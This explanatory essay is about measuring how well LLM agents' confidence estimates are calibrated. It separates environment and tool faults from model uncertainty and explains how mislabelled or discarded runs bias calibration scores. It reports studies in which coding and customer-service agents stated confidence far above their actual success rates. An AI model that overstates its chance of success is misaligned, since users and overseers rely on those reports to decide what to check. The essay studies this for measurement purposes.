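# Separating environment noise from model uncertainty when measuring an agent's calibration

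## Confidence, calibration and the two kinds of uncertainty in agents

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter and reading the results. Many agents also estimate their probability of success, which people use to decide whether to check the work. Calibration is how closely these estimates match actual success rates. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80% of the runs it gives an 80% chance of success will succeed. Calibration is harder to measure for agents than for models that only answer questions, because an agent can fail for reasons outside the model.

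Suppose an agent has to find out when a museum closes today. Its search tool returns a copy of the museum's page saved last spring, and the agent correctly reads the closing time as six o'clock. It answers "six" with 80% confidence. The museum now closes at five, so the grader marks the run as a failure. This one failure is weak evidence that 80% was too high, since one in five answers at that confidence should be wrong. But suppose the tool often returns old pages, and forty of the agent's next hundred answers at 80% are wrong. The agent now measures as overconfident by twenty points, though it may have read every page correctly. Whether that is a defect in its judgment depends on whether it could have known the pages were old, and on whether the 80% was meant to account for old pages.

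Search seems to raise a model's confidence in its wrong answers. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a small model (3 billion parameters) on factual questions without tools, with a search tool, and with a search tool after reinforcement learning to use it. On the questions it got wrong in all three set-ups, its average confidence was 88% without search, 90% with it and 95% after the training. A code interpreter had the opposite effect on competition mathematics, where the figures were 97%, 92% and 87%, in the same order. Xuan and colleagues attribute the rise with search to noise in the retrieved text. That may be right, but none of the set-ups supplied clean search results, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of bad pages from the effect of having a search tool.

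### Where an agent's confidence comes from

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach et al., 2026) distinguishes the model, which has no memory between calls and cannot act by itself, from the agent, which runs the model in a loop of reading the current state, choosing an action, carrying it out and observing the result. The software that runs the loop is the harness, which the paper counts as part of the agent. The environment is everything the agent acts on or through, including tools, web pages, simulated users, servers and test machines. A trajectory is the full sequence of actions and observations in one run. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026) writes it as $(s_0, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_T, o_T)$, a starting state followed by an action and an observation for each of $T$ steps.

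An observation can be wrong. Environment noise is any variation in tool outputs, machines or simulated users that the agent did not cause. A tool fault is a narrower term for when a tool, or another part of the environment, does not behave as specified. A fault is silent if it produces no error message. The old museum page is a silent fault if the tool's specification requires current pages. If the specification has no such requirement, the page is environment noise but not a fault.

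Confidence is a probability of success that the agent states or that some method computes for it. The simplest method is to ask the agent for a percentage. Another uses the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens (words and pieces of words) that it wrote. A third runs the model several times and measures how far the answers agree. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-offs between these methods. Token probabilities require no extra computation, but most leading models do not consistently provide them. Agreement between samples needs no special access, but ten samples of a fifty-step run take ten times as much computation as one, and it is hard to decide when two different actions amount to the same thing, in the way that "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. Stated confidence is easy to obtain and always available, but it has the least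 theory behind it, because nothing ties the number a model writes to any frequency of success. An agent can also give a confidence at every step, but one cannot simply multiply these to get a confidence for the whole trajectory, because the outcomes of steps depend on one another.

### Three scores for the same ten runs

Write $Y = 1$ for a run that succeeds, $Y = 0$ for one that fails, and $c$ for the confidence. Confidence is calibrated if

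$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

for every value $p$ that the agent uses. With a finite number of runs nobody can check this value by value, so the usual practice is to sort runs into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and take the average gap. That average is the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{success rate}_m - \text{mean confidence}_m\,\bigr|$$

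where $n_m$ of the $n$ runs fall in group $m$.

Suppose an agent makes ten runs and estimates its chance of success on each. It gave five runs a 90% chance, and three succeeded, a gap of 0.30. It gave three runs a 70% chance, and two succeeded, a gap of 0.03. It gave two runs a 40% chance, and one succeeded, a gap of 0.10. The ECE weights each gap by its share of the runs, so it is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.18.

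That number depends on how the runs are binned. If all ten go into one bin, the mean confidence is 74%, the success rate is 60%, and the ECE drops to 0.14, because underconfidence in the lowest group cancels some of the overconfidence in the highest. Lin and colleagues note that the choice of bins can change which method ranks best. With so few runs, the ECE also depends on chance. An agent with a true success rate of 90% would still succeed in three or fewer of five runs about 8% of the time.

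The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, and it doesn't require bins. A failure at 90% confidence scores 0.81 and a success at 90% scores 0.01, so lower is better. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half, and a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows all three scores for the agent above and for two other ways of assigning confidence to the same ten runs.

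| Confidence given to the ten runs | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% five times, 70% three times, 40% twice | 0.18 | 0.284 | 0.52 |
| 60% every time | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 80% for five runs (four succeed), 40% for the other five (two succeed) | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |

The constant forecast in the middle row is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for deciding which runs to check. It even has a better Brier score than the agent. The Brier score is a base-rate term, here 0.240, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a reward for telling easy runs from hard ones. The agent's penalty is 0.047 and its reward is only 0.003, while both are zero for the constant forecast. Only the forecast in the bottom row is both calibrated and informative.

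Real agents show something close to the middle row. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents attempt 100 software tasks, then had a second agent built on the same model read each finished patch and estimate its chance of being correct. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73% and the success rate was 35%, for an ECE of 0.42. Fitting a curve that converts stated confidence into observed frequency reduced the ECE to 0.01. But this rescaling doesn't change the order of the runs, and the AUROC before it was 0.58, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.70, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. The rescaled estimates are therefore right on average but give little information about any one patch. With Gemini 3 Pro, the average estimate was 77%, the success rate was 22%, and the AUROC was 0.51.

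Oh and colleagues found a similar result on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. They tested token probabilities and stated confidence on two models in two domains, and the AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.69.

### Chance and ignorance

The bottom row of the table also illustrates how missing knowledge can look like chance. Someone with only the constant forecast might have attributed the 40% failure rate to bad luck, but a better-informed forecaster could partly predict which runs would fail. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) gives a language-model example. A model that predicts every next word from overall word frequencies, ignoring the sentence so far, is fully calibrated but has missed almost everything there was to know.

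The two kinds of uncertainty are normally called aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance and remains however much information the model has, while epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge and could be removed with more information. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili may give each answer a 50% chance in both cases, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word.

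A single probability cannot show which case one is in. To tell them apart, the usual approach considers many versions of a model, all compatible with the training data, and asks whether they disagree. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) is an early source for this way of splitting uncertainty. In the notation of Lin and colleagues, with $x$ for the input, $y$ for the answer and $\theta$ for the model's parameters (its weights), it reads

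$$H\bigl(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x, \theta)]\bigr) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[H(p(y \mid x, \theta))\bigr] + I(y; \theta \mid x)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of spread that is zero when the answer is certain and one bit for an even split between two answers. The left side is the total predictive entropy, which is the entropy of the versions' average forecast. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the versions' individual forecasts, and this is the aleatoric part. The last term is the mutual information between the answer and the parameters, or how much one would learn about the answer by finding out which version is right. It represents the epistemic part, and it is large when the versions disagree and zero when they all give the same forecast.

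Suppose two versions of the model both give 50% to "head". The average is 50%, so the total entropy is one bit. Each version's own entropy is also one bit, so the mutual information is zero and all the uncertainty is due to chance. If one version instead gives 90% and the other 10%, the average is still 50% and the total is still one bit. But each version's own entropy is only 0.47 bits, so the remaining 0.53 bits are due to disagreement between the versions.

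However, a deployed language model is a single checkpoint with one set of weights. With only one version there is no disagreement, so the last term is zero whatever the model has learned. Lin and colleagues point out that the formula then assigns all the uncertainty to chance, including the part due to ignorance. A model that splits its probability evenly between two answers for "kichwa" would be assigned one bit of chance and no ignorance, when it should be the reverse. Drawing twenty answers from the same checkpoint does not help, because their spread estimates only the first term.

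Researchers therefore build substitutes for the missing versions, for instance by training several small sets of add-on weights for one model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that these recover only some of the ignorance, because whatever every member of the ensemble fails to know stays in the first term, under chance. In the public model families they fitted, a tenfold increase in size cut the disagreement between members by roughly a quarter to a third. The shared error fell faster still, so ensembles of large models reveal a bigger share of the ignorance that is left. Members that share more of their training before they branch disagree less, which counts against saving compute by building an ensemble around a single finished model. A model's internal states may still hold information about what it doesn't know. Lin and colleagues cite work in which small classifiers reading those states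 could separate questions that nobody can answer from questions that a larger model can.

### What tools add, and what the model's own dice add

For agents, Lin and colleagues extend the classical pair to five sources of uncertainty.

| Source | Example | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | An instruction with several valid readings | Ask the user |
| Epistemic | A fact the model lacks, or has in an outdated form | Look it up, or hand the task over |
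| Tools and environment | An unreliable service, contradictory search results | Repeat the query, check another source |
| Accumulation | An early misreading that later steps build on | Replan or go back |
| Other agents | Several agents agree because they share an error | Weigh the claims, keep dissenting views |

They acknowledge that the rows overlap, and the third is the hardest to classify. When a tool returns a bad result, the noise is chance from the agent's point of view, because it is in the observation and no knowledge stored in the model would have removed it. But the agent may be able to reduce the uncertainty at the next step. If a search tool times out at random on 10% of queries, a second try lowers the chance of failure to 1%. Retrying may not help with the stale museum page, because the same query may well return the same old copy ten times, but checking the museum's own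 website would settle the matter.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, would settle such cases by calling uncertainty epistemic if some available experiment could reduce it. The classification then depends on which tools the agent has and how many calls it can make. The first row of the table, for example, would become epistemic, since asking the user removes the ambiguity. This seems the right way to think about agents, but not everyone uses the terms this way. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, equate aleatoric uncertainty with randomness in the environment, which the agent "cannot eliminate but must robustly handle", and epistemic uncertainty with the agent's faulty reasoning. They add that the two become entangled during a run, because a mistake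 the agent writes into its history becomes part of the situation every later step starts from. A fault in the search tool can likewise become the agent's false belief, once the agent has copied "closes at six" into its notes. Splitting a whole trajectory's entropy by action and observation runs into the same difficulty.

The table omits one source of variation, sampling randomness. A language model usually draws each token at random from the probabilities it has computed, so two runs can diverge at the first step even if the task and the environment are identical. This is not environment noise, since nothing outside the model has changed. It also differs from a lack of knowledge, since a model capable of fixing a bug may still, in one run out of ten, draw a first step that leads nowhere. Sampling randomness can also be harmless, when the different draws are equally good ways to do the task.

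Wiedmann and colleagues ran agents on four scientific tasks, with 432 configurations per task and five runs per configuration. In 42% of the configurations, some runs finished and others did not. The share was 72% for predicting how RNA molecules fold, the hardest task to finish. Sampling must account for part of this variation, but each run also had a wall-clock limit of five, ten or twenty minutes, so a run could time out because of a slow machine as well as an unlucky sample.

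## Choosing which kind of success the confidence should predict

When a slow machine pushes a run past its time limit, the user gets no result, even if the model was a minute away from a correct one. Whether the agent was wrong to be 80% confident depends on which kind of success the 80% referred to. It could be system success, which means that the run reaches its goal in the environment as it is, faults included, or working-tool success, which means that the run reaches its goal or would have done so if the environment had worked as specified. Anyone measuring calibration has to choose between the two before collecting data, because the same confidence can be accurate for one and far off for the other.

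Suppose an agent's tools work in 80% of its runs. The agent succeeds in 90% of those runs and in none of the others, so its system success rate is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If faults occur at random, the agent would also have succeeded in 90% of the faulty runs had the tools worked, so its working-tool success rate is 90%.

| Confidence stated on every run | Scored against system success (72%) | Scored against working-tool success (90%) |
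|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 points too high | Correct |
| 72% | Correct | 18 points too low |

### Who needs which

A user deciding whether to rely on a run needs the probability of system success. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose of confidence as helping users decide whether to act, verify or defer. The cause of a failure makes no difference to that decision. System success is also easier to measure, since it requires only the grader's verdict. However, it depends on the environment as much as on the agent. If the tools start working in 95% of runs, system success rises to 85.5%, and an agent that still states 72% is underconfident by 13.5 points even though it hasn't changed. Confidence calibrated for system success therefore needs adjusting before anyone uses it where the fault rate is different.

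A developer who wants to judge the model needs working-tool success. Otherwise a model tested during a week when the search tool often fails will look worse than an equally good one tested after the tool recovers. SWE-bench and WebArena, common benchmarks that test agents on software and web tasks, do not separate tool failures from the model's own. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a taxonomy of failures in the infrastructure that serves language models, points out that these benchmarks attribute every failure to the agent or the model. Their scores are rates of system success, though people often read them as measures of the model.

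One objection to working-tool success is that it doesn't penalize agents for handling faults badly. Suppose two agents both succeed in 90% of runs when their tools work, and a tool fails in 20% of runs. When that happens, one agent gives up and the other retries, and the retry works four times out of five. Their system success rates are 72% and 86.4%, but their working-tool success rates are both 90%. Rabanser and colleagues treat retries and fallbacks as part of an agent's own reliability, and they measure them separately from calibration. They divide the success rate with faults by the success rate without them, capping the result at 1. The two agents would score 0.80 and 0.96. A developer who chooses working-tool success should also report a figure like this.

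Working-tool success is also harder to measure, because nobody observes what would have happened in the faulty runs if the tools had worked. The simplest estimate is the success rate of the other runs. This is correct only if faults are equally common in easy and hard tasks, which they may not be. Long tasks involve more tool calls, so they have more faults, and they are often harder. If 20% of runs are faulty, and the agent succeeds in 90% of the rest but would have succeeded in only 60% of the faulty ones with working tools, its working-tool success rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 84%, and the simplest estimate is six points too high. The only direct check is to rerun the tasks from the faulty runs with working tools.

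### What counts as working

"Worked as specified" also needs a written definition, because some failures are hard to classify. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), language models placed orders for companies in a simulated supply chain. If a call to a model failed, the simulation recorded an order of zero and a rule violation. Eight calls to a model called Luna failed because the experiment exceeded an account limit of 20 requests a minute, and the failures stopped once the software kept to the limit. Seven calls to DeepSeek failed in a later round because the model used its whole allowance of 12,000 tokens on hidden reasoning and never wrote an answer. These failures look the same in a log that shows only a missing order. A sensible specification would count only the DeepSeek failures against the model, since using up the allowance is the model's own behaviour and the request limit has nothing to do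 with the model. *MANGO Arena* recommends reporting the cases where an agent never decided as a separate number, which at least separates them from bad decisions.

Time limits are harder to classify. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the failed trials on version 2.1 were timeouts. With GPT 5.4, a longer limit closed a gap of 20 percentage points between harnesses. The researchers regard the limit as part of the measurement's specification, so the event to predict is "solves the task within the limit", and a timeout is an ordinary failure. But they also require the environment to give a known-correct solution room to run. Where a limit on time, memory or processors was too tight, they raised it to at least 1.5 times what that solution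 and the grading tests had needed. This suggests a workable rule for other measurements: if a known-correct solution cannot finish in an environment, the environment did not work as specified.

### Before the run or after it

Even with the event fixed, the right confidence depends on when the agent reports it. Before the run, an agent may know that its tools fail in 20% of runs, but it can't know whether they will fail in this one. In the example, the best it can do is state 72% for system success every time. After the run, if it noticed whether the tools worked, it can state 90% when they did and 0% when they didn't. Both ways of reporting are perfectly calibrated.

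Their Brier scores are very different, however. When a calibrated agent states a confidence of $p$, the average squared error is $p(1-p)$. The constant 72% therefore scores 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016. The later report scores 0.09 on the 80% of runs with working tools and zero on the rest, for an average of 0.072. Write $Y$ for the outcome and $W$ for whether the tools worked. The two scores are then linked by the law of total variance:

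$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}_{0.2016} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid W)\bigr]}_{0.072} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid W]\bigr)}_{0.1296}$$

The last term is the variance due to the environment, which is also the most that an agent can gain by noticing faults. The AUROC rises too, from 0.50 to 0.86, but only because the agent has learned whether the tools were working. It has become no better at telling its good work from its bad work. So when one agent reports its confidence beforehand and another reports it afterwards, it is easy to mistake a difference in timing for a difference in judgment.

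The agent gets the full gain only if every fault is visible. Suppose half of the faults produce an error message and half are silent. The agent can state 0% confidence on the 10% of runs with an error message. The remaining runs include the silent faults, and 72 of every 90 remaining runs succeed, so the right confidence for those runs is 80%, not 90%. The Brier score is then 0.144, which reflects less than half of the possible improvement.

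If faults strike at random, noticing one should not change the agent's confidence in working-tool success. With working tools, the agent would have succeeded in 90% of the faulty runs, so if its confidence drops to 0% after an outage, it is 90 points too low on those runs. The same drop is correct for system success. The prompt therefore has to specify which event the agent is predicting, and small differences in wording can matter. In the coding experiments described earlier, Kaddour and colleagues asked before the run for the probability of success, and after it for the probability that the patch was correct. These are practically the same event when the test machines are reliable, but a correct patch can fail if the test server runs out of memory.

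Kaddour and colleagues define the quantity they want as the probability of success given the information available at the time, which is the right definition for any of these reports. In their experiments, having more information mostly did not improve the estimates, though it should have. The AUROC was 0.62 before the run and 0.58 after it for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro. None of these differences is statistically significant alone, though all three are in the same direction. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewing agent. When they asked for confidence partway through the runs, it fell over time in 97% of Claude's runs, but by about as much in the successes as in the failures. The reviewing agents could read files but not run tests, so the experiment does not show how well agents make use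 of a visible outage.

*Last Step Matters* (2026) had agents report a confidence with each tool call. Halfway through, the average confidence was 77% and the success rate was 31%, for an ECE of 0.46. By the end, the average confidence had fallen to 65%, which was still far too high, and the ECE had fallen to 0.34.

### Not knowing how often a tool fails

So far the agent has known that its tools fail in 20% of runs. Usually it has to estimate this rate from experience, so its uncertainty about whether the next call will fail comes partly from chance and may also come from not knowing the failure rate. Oh and colleagues leave this out of their framework for agent uncertainty, but they acknowledge that tools can be unreliable and suggest that a fuller account would model how far the agent should trust tool outputs.

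For a single tool the calculation is simple. Suppose that before the first call the agent considers every fault rate between 0 and 100% equally plausible, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After $k$ faults in $n$ calls, the predicted fault rate is

$$m = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

and the variance of the next call, coded 1 for a fault and 0 otherwise, splits into two parts:

$$m(1-m) = \underbrace{\frac{m(1-m)}{n+3}}_{\text{ignorance of the rate}} + \underbrace{\frac{n+2}{n+3}\,m(1-m)}_{\text{chance}}$$

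With 2 faults in 10 calls, the prediction is 3/12, or 25%. This is higher than the observed 20% because the prior alone predicts 50%, and ten calls are too few to make its effect negligible. The table compares this with 20 faults in 100 calls.

| | 2 faults in 10 calls | 20 faults in 100 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted fault rate | 25% | 20.6% |
| Range that contains the true rate with 95% probability | 6% to 52% | 13% to 29% |
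| Variance of the next call | 0.1875 | 0.1635 |
| Part due to ignorance | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Part due to chance | 0.173 | 0.162 |

The longer record cuts the variance from ignorance of the fault rate to about a ninth and hardly changes the variance from chance. For a single call, this ignorance matters little, accounting for only 8% of the variance even after a record of ten calls. It matters much more over many calls, because chance partly averages out while a wrong estimate of the rate affects every call in the same direction. For the total number of faults in the next 100 calls, ignorance accounts for 89% of the variance after the short record and about half after the long one. An operator planning for a whole day of runs should therefore care far more about the length of the record than a user with a single question does.

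Not knowing the fault rate also affects an agent's measured calibration. Suppose each run needs one tool call and the true fault rate is 20%. After seeing 2 faults in 10 calls, the agent should estimate the chance of system success as 0.9 × 0.75, or 67.5%. After 20 faults in 100 calls, it should estimate 71.5%. The true figure is 72%, so with the short record the agent is underconfident by 4.5 points even though it reasoned correctly from what it knew. Giving it the tool's full record would remove most of that gap.

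A record like this only helps if someone can tell which calls were faulty. If a search tool silently returns old pages, the agent can't learn the fault rate by running a thousand more searches, but it could get a reasonable estimate by comparing a few dozen results with the museums' own websites. More generally, *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same sort would remove and a part that only data from a different source would remove.

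### Whether the two labels suit agents

The calculation above attributes most of the variance to chance because it concerns a single call, but an agent may be able to call again. For the agent that retried after a fault, tool faults prevented success in only 4% of runs instead of 20%, and the variance due to the environment falls from 0.13 to 0.03. One extra call removed three quarters of the variance that had looked irreducible. By the definition of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, that part was epistemic for the agent that could retry and would be aleatoric for one that could not.

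Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) addressed this problem for engineering risk analysis in *Aleatory or epistemic?*. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it and aleatory (their word for aleatoric) if not. On this view, the labels are a practical convention for marking which uncertainties someone intends to reduce.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that two labels, aleatoric and epistemic, are too few for interactive agents. At any point in a conversation, the agent has some uncertainty about the answer given what it has read so far. At that moment alone, the uncertainty is irreducible and so aleatoric. But the agent could ask another question or look something up, which makes the same uncertainty epistemic. One could call it epistemic until the agent stops asking and aleatoric from then on, but it would become epistemic again as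 soon as the agent thought of a new question. Kirchhof and colleagues would rather study how agents can recognise missing information in a request, ask for it, and explain any remaining doubt in words. They accept that numbers are better when another program has to act on the confidence, for instance by handing over every run whose confidence is below some threshold.

Kirchhof and colleagues also object that researchers define aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in contradictory ways. Suppose the evidence leaves only two hypotheses about a tool, that it always fails or that it never does. Epistemic uncertainty is then as high as it can be if it means disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero if it means the number of hypotheses that remain. The two kinds are also hard to tell apart in practice. They cite experiments by Mucsányi and others in which estimates of aleatoric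 and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so the estimates were measuring nearly the same thing. This seems to me a problem with the estimators more than with the distinction.

The two parts separate exactly in the fault-rate calculation because only one number is unknown and the record of calls provides direct evidence about it.

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, agree that two labels cannot cover everything researchers want to measure. Researchers need separate names for how unsure a model is, how much that uncertainty would shrink with more data, how well the model performs, and how spread out the data are.

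There is still a good case for keeping the labels. Kirchhof and colleagues themselves say the terms quickly convey what a method is for and remain useful for choosing training data, as long as authors define them. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a calibration method for classifiers, stresses what the competing definitions have in common, but accepts that an additional measurement can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) summarises a stronger defence from Sale and others, who hold that the division is always relative to a stated set-up, so the same uncertainty can be aleatoric in one set-up and epistemic in another without contradiction.

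Alamri and colleagues accept this provided that authors name the resource that would reduce the uncertainty. They illustrate this with small neural networks trained on a problem whose true probabilities they knew. Networks with only one or two hidden units remained too uncertain however much data they received, but wider networks did not. A researcher who varied only the data would have attributed the excess uncertainty to noise.

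For an agent, the relevant resources are retries, other sources and questions to the user. Once a study states which of these the agent had, most of the dispute no longer affects the measurement. Reporting that the environment contributes 0.13 to the variance without retries and 0.03 with one retry is more informative than calling either number aleatoric.

### A checklist to complete before the first run

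Whoever sets up the measurement should decide four things, write them down, and include them in the prompt that asks for the confidence. For the agent that looks up a museum's closing time, the entries might be as follows.

| To settle | For a user relying on the answer | For a developer judging the model |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The agent gives today's correct closing time | The agent gives the correct time, or would have done so if the search tool had returned current pages |
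| Time of report | After the last step, before the user sees the answer | Before the first search, and again after the last step, with separate scores |
| Information available | The task, the whole trajectory and the search tool's record over its last 100 checked calls | The task and the trajectory so far |
| Retries allowed | One repeat of a failed search and one visit to the museum's own website | The same, with a count of how often the agent used them |

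## How wrongly charged failures distort calibration scores

Even with a written definition of success, a person or program must decide whether each run meets it. For working-tool success, that means judging whether the model or the environment caused each failure. This judgment, called attribution, is sometimes wrong. A wrongly charged failure pairs the agent's confidence with the wrong outcome, which is a kind of label error, and its effect on a calibration score is fairly easy to calculate.

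### What label errors do to the curve

Let $Y = 1$ if a run was truly a working-tool success and $A = 1$ if it was recorded as one. Let $a$ be the probability that a true failure is recorded as a success, and $b$ the probability that a true success is recorded as a success. A perfect record has $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. Suppose for now that $a$ and $b$ are the same at every confidence level.

Among the runs with a given confidence, a share $m$ are true successes, and the record counts a fraction $b$ of them as successes. The remaining $1 - m$ are true failures, and the record counts a fraction $a$ of those as successes. The recorded success rate is therefore

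$$r = bm + a(1-m) = a + (b-a)\,m$$

This equals the true rate only where $m = a + (b-a)m$, which happens at

$$m^* = \frac{a}{a + 1 - b}$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $r - m^* = (b-a)(m - m^*)$. Each recorded rate is closer to $m^*$ than the true rate is, by the same factor $b - a$. This flattens the reliability curve, which plots success rate against confidence, and pivots it around $m^*$.

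A perfectly calibrated agent could have $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.85$ if, for example, a lenient test passes 5% of its wrong answers and unnoticed tool faults turn 15% of its true successes into recorded failures. The curves then cross at 0.05/0.20, or 25%.

| Confidence, equal to the true success rate | Recorded success rate | How the agent looks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 3 points underconfident |
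| 25% | 25% | Calibrated |
| 50% | 45% | 5 points overconfident |
| 70% | 61% | 9 points overconfident |
| 90% | 77% | 13 points overconfident |

If this agent states a 90% chance of success on half of its runs and 10% on the other half, wrongly charged failures raise its ECE from 0 to 0.08 and its Brier score from 0.09 to 0.15, and lower its AUROC from 0.90 to 0.82. Collecting more runs makes these values more precise but doesn't correct them. Wrongly charged failures can also hide real miscalibration. An agent that states 77% on runs it would complete 90% of the time looks perfectly calibrated on this record, though it is underconfident by 13 points.

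The same formula applies to language models that grade other models' answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. The crossing point is 75%. For a calibrated agent that states 50% confidence, this judge would record a 60% success rate, making the agent look underconfident. So the direction of the distortion depends on which error is more common and on where the agent's confidence usually lies.

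Some tasks in real benchmarks have had far worse error rates than these. Graders for some command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 rejected valid solutions. Buchanan and colleagues found that the average pass rate on the polyglot-c-py task rose from 5% to 80% after maintainers repaired its tests. If the agents' work was equally good both times, the old tests had accepted at most one correct solution in sixteen, so $b$ was about 0.06. The overfull-hbox task had the opposite error, because a broken build left its grader without a correct answer to compare with. Its pass rate fell from 53% to 37% after the repair. If the broken grader accepted every correct output, it also accepted about a quarter of the wrong ones, so $a$ was about 0.26.

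Errors like these probably do not explain most of the overconfidence that researchers have measured in agents. In Kaddour and colleagues' coding experiments, the average estimate was 73% and the success rate was 35%. For that estimate to have been right, the tests would have had to reject at least 52% of the correct patches. Tests for single tasks have rejected that large a share, but here it would have to be the average across the whole benchmark.

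### Two wrong charges in a hundred runs

Suppose a calibrated agent makes 100 runs at 70% confidence, and 70 of them would succeed if the tools worked. Tool faults cause ten of those 70 to fail, and the evaluation counts these failures as the model's. The recorded success rate is then 60%, so the agent looks ten percentage points overconfident.

Suppose instead that the tools work, but someone blames 15 of the model's 30 errors on the tools and drops those runs. The record then has 70 successes in 85 runs, or 82%, and the same agent looks 12 points underconfident.

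The formula above does not cover the dropped runs, because they vanish instead of changing label. If a share $d$ of the true failures disappears, the recorded rate is

$$r = \frac{m}{1 - d\,(1-m)}$$

Excusing half of the model's errors ($d = 0.5$) raises a measured success rate of 90% to 95%, 50% to 67% and 10% to 18%. Excusing errors raises the whole calibration curve, most near the middle, whereas charging tool faults to the model lowers it most at the top.

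### Why dropping a run is a selection decision

Researchers often discard runs with "infrastructure errors", such as a crashed server or an interface that stopped responding. This changes which runs the score describes, and studies differ in what they discard. *Group of Skills* (2026), which tests ways of giving agents stored instructions, excludes outages, environment crashes and logging failures, but keeps timeouts as failures. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) excludes nothing because of errors and lists the anomalies, including five Terminal-Bench items whose tests timed out at every setting. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) never counts episodes with infrastructure errors and reruns them instead. Its researchers adopted that rule after their first experiment scored 30 lost connections to the model as failures.

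The right choice depends on how the runs are selected. Suppose again that a calibrated agent makes 100 runs at 70% confidence, and that a fault affects 20 of them at random. With working tools, 14 of those 20 would have succeeded and 6 would have failed. The agent recovers from the fault in 7 of the 14, and it succeeds in 56 of the 80 runs without a fault.

| What happens to the runs that met a fault | Successes and runs counted | Recorded rate |
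|---|---|---|
| All stay in | 63 of 100 | 63% |
| Those that failed because of the fault drop out | 63 of 93 | 68% |
| Those that failed for any reason drop out | 63 of 87 | 72% |
| All drop out, including the successes | 56 of 80 | 70% |

Only the last rule gives the right answer, but people are least likely to use it because they rarely investigate successful runs. Under the middle two rules, whether a run is kept depends on its outcome, which biases the sample even though every judgment about the cause was correct. Reruns have the same problem. If the researcher reruns only the 13 failures, each has a 70% chance of succeeding, and the expected overall success rate is 72%. The robot study avoids this bias for its vision system. During one outage, the agent answered that vision was down, and the grader marked the answer as a failure. The researchers now treat every episode with a connection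 error in that system as inconclusive, "whatever its outcome".

Medical statistics has a close parallel, because hospitals learn the outcome for only some patients. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulated a perfectly calibrated risk model with some outcomes missing. When outcomes were missing completely at random, the calibration curve became less precise but was otherwise unchanged. When an outcome's chance of being missing depended on the outcome itself, the same model seemed to predict too much or too little risk, depending on which outcomes were more likely to be missing.

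A researcher who has already discarded failed runs can check whether losing them is likely to have biased the results. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600,000 samples of model behaviour for *Propensity Inference*, and about 6% failed to complete. They name two patterns that would have been worrying. The model's own outputs might cause the errors, for instance if a certain action crashes the environment. Or errors might strike API calls at random, which would remove more of the longer runs, and those tend to have different outcomes. They found neither pattern in their logs. More than 95% of the errors came from external infrastructure, in bursts during which every new run failed, so most of the failed runs probably stopped before the model had written anything. A calibration study could do the same check by recording the step at which each discarded run stopped.

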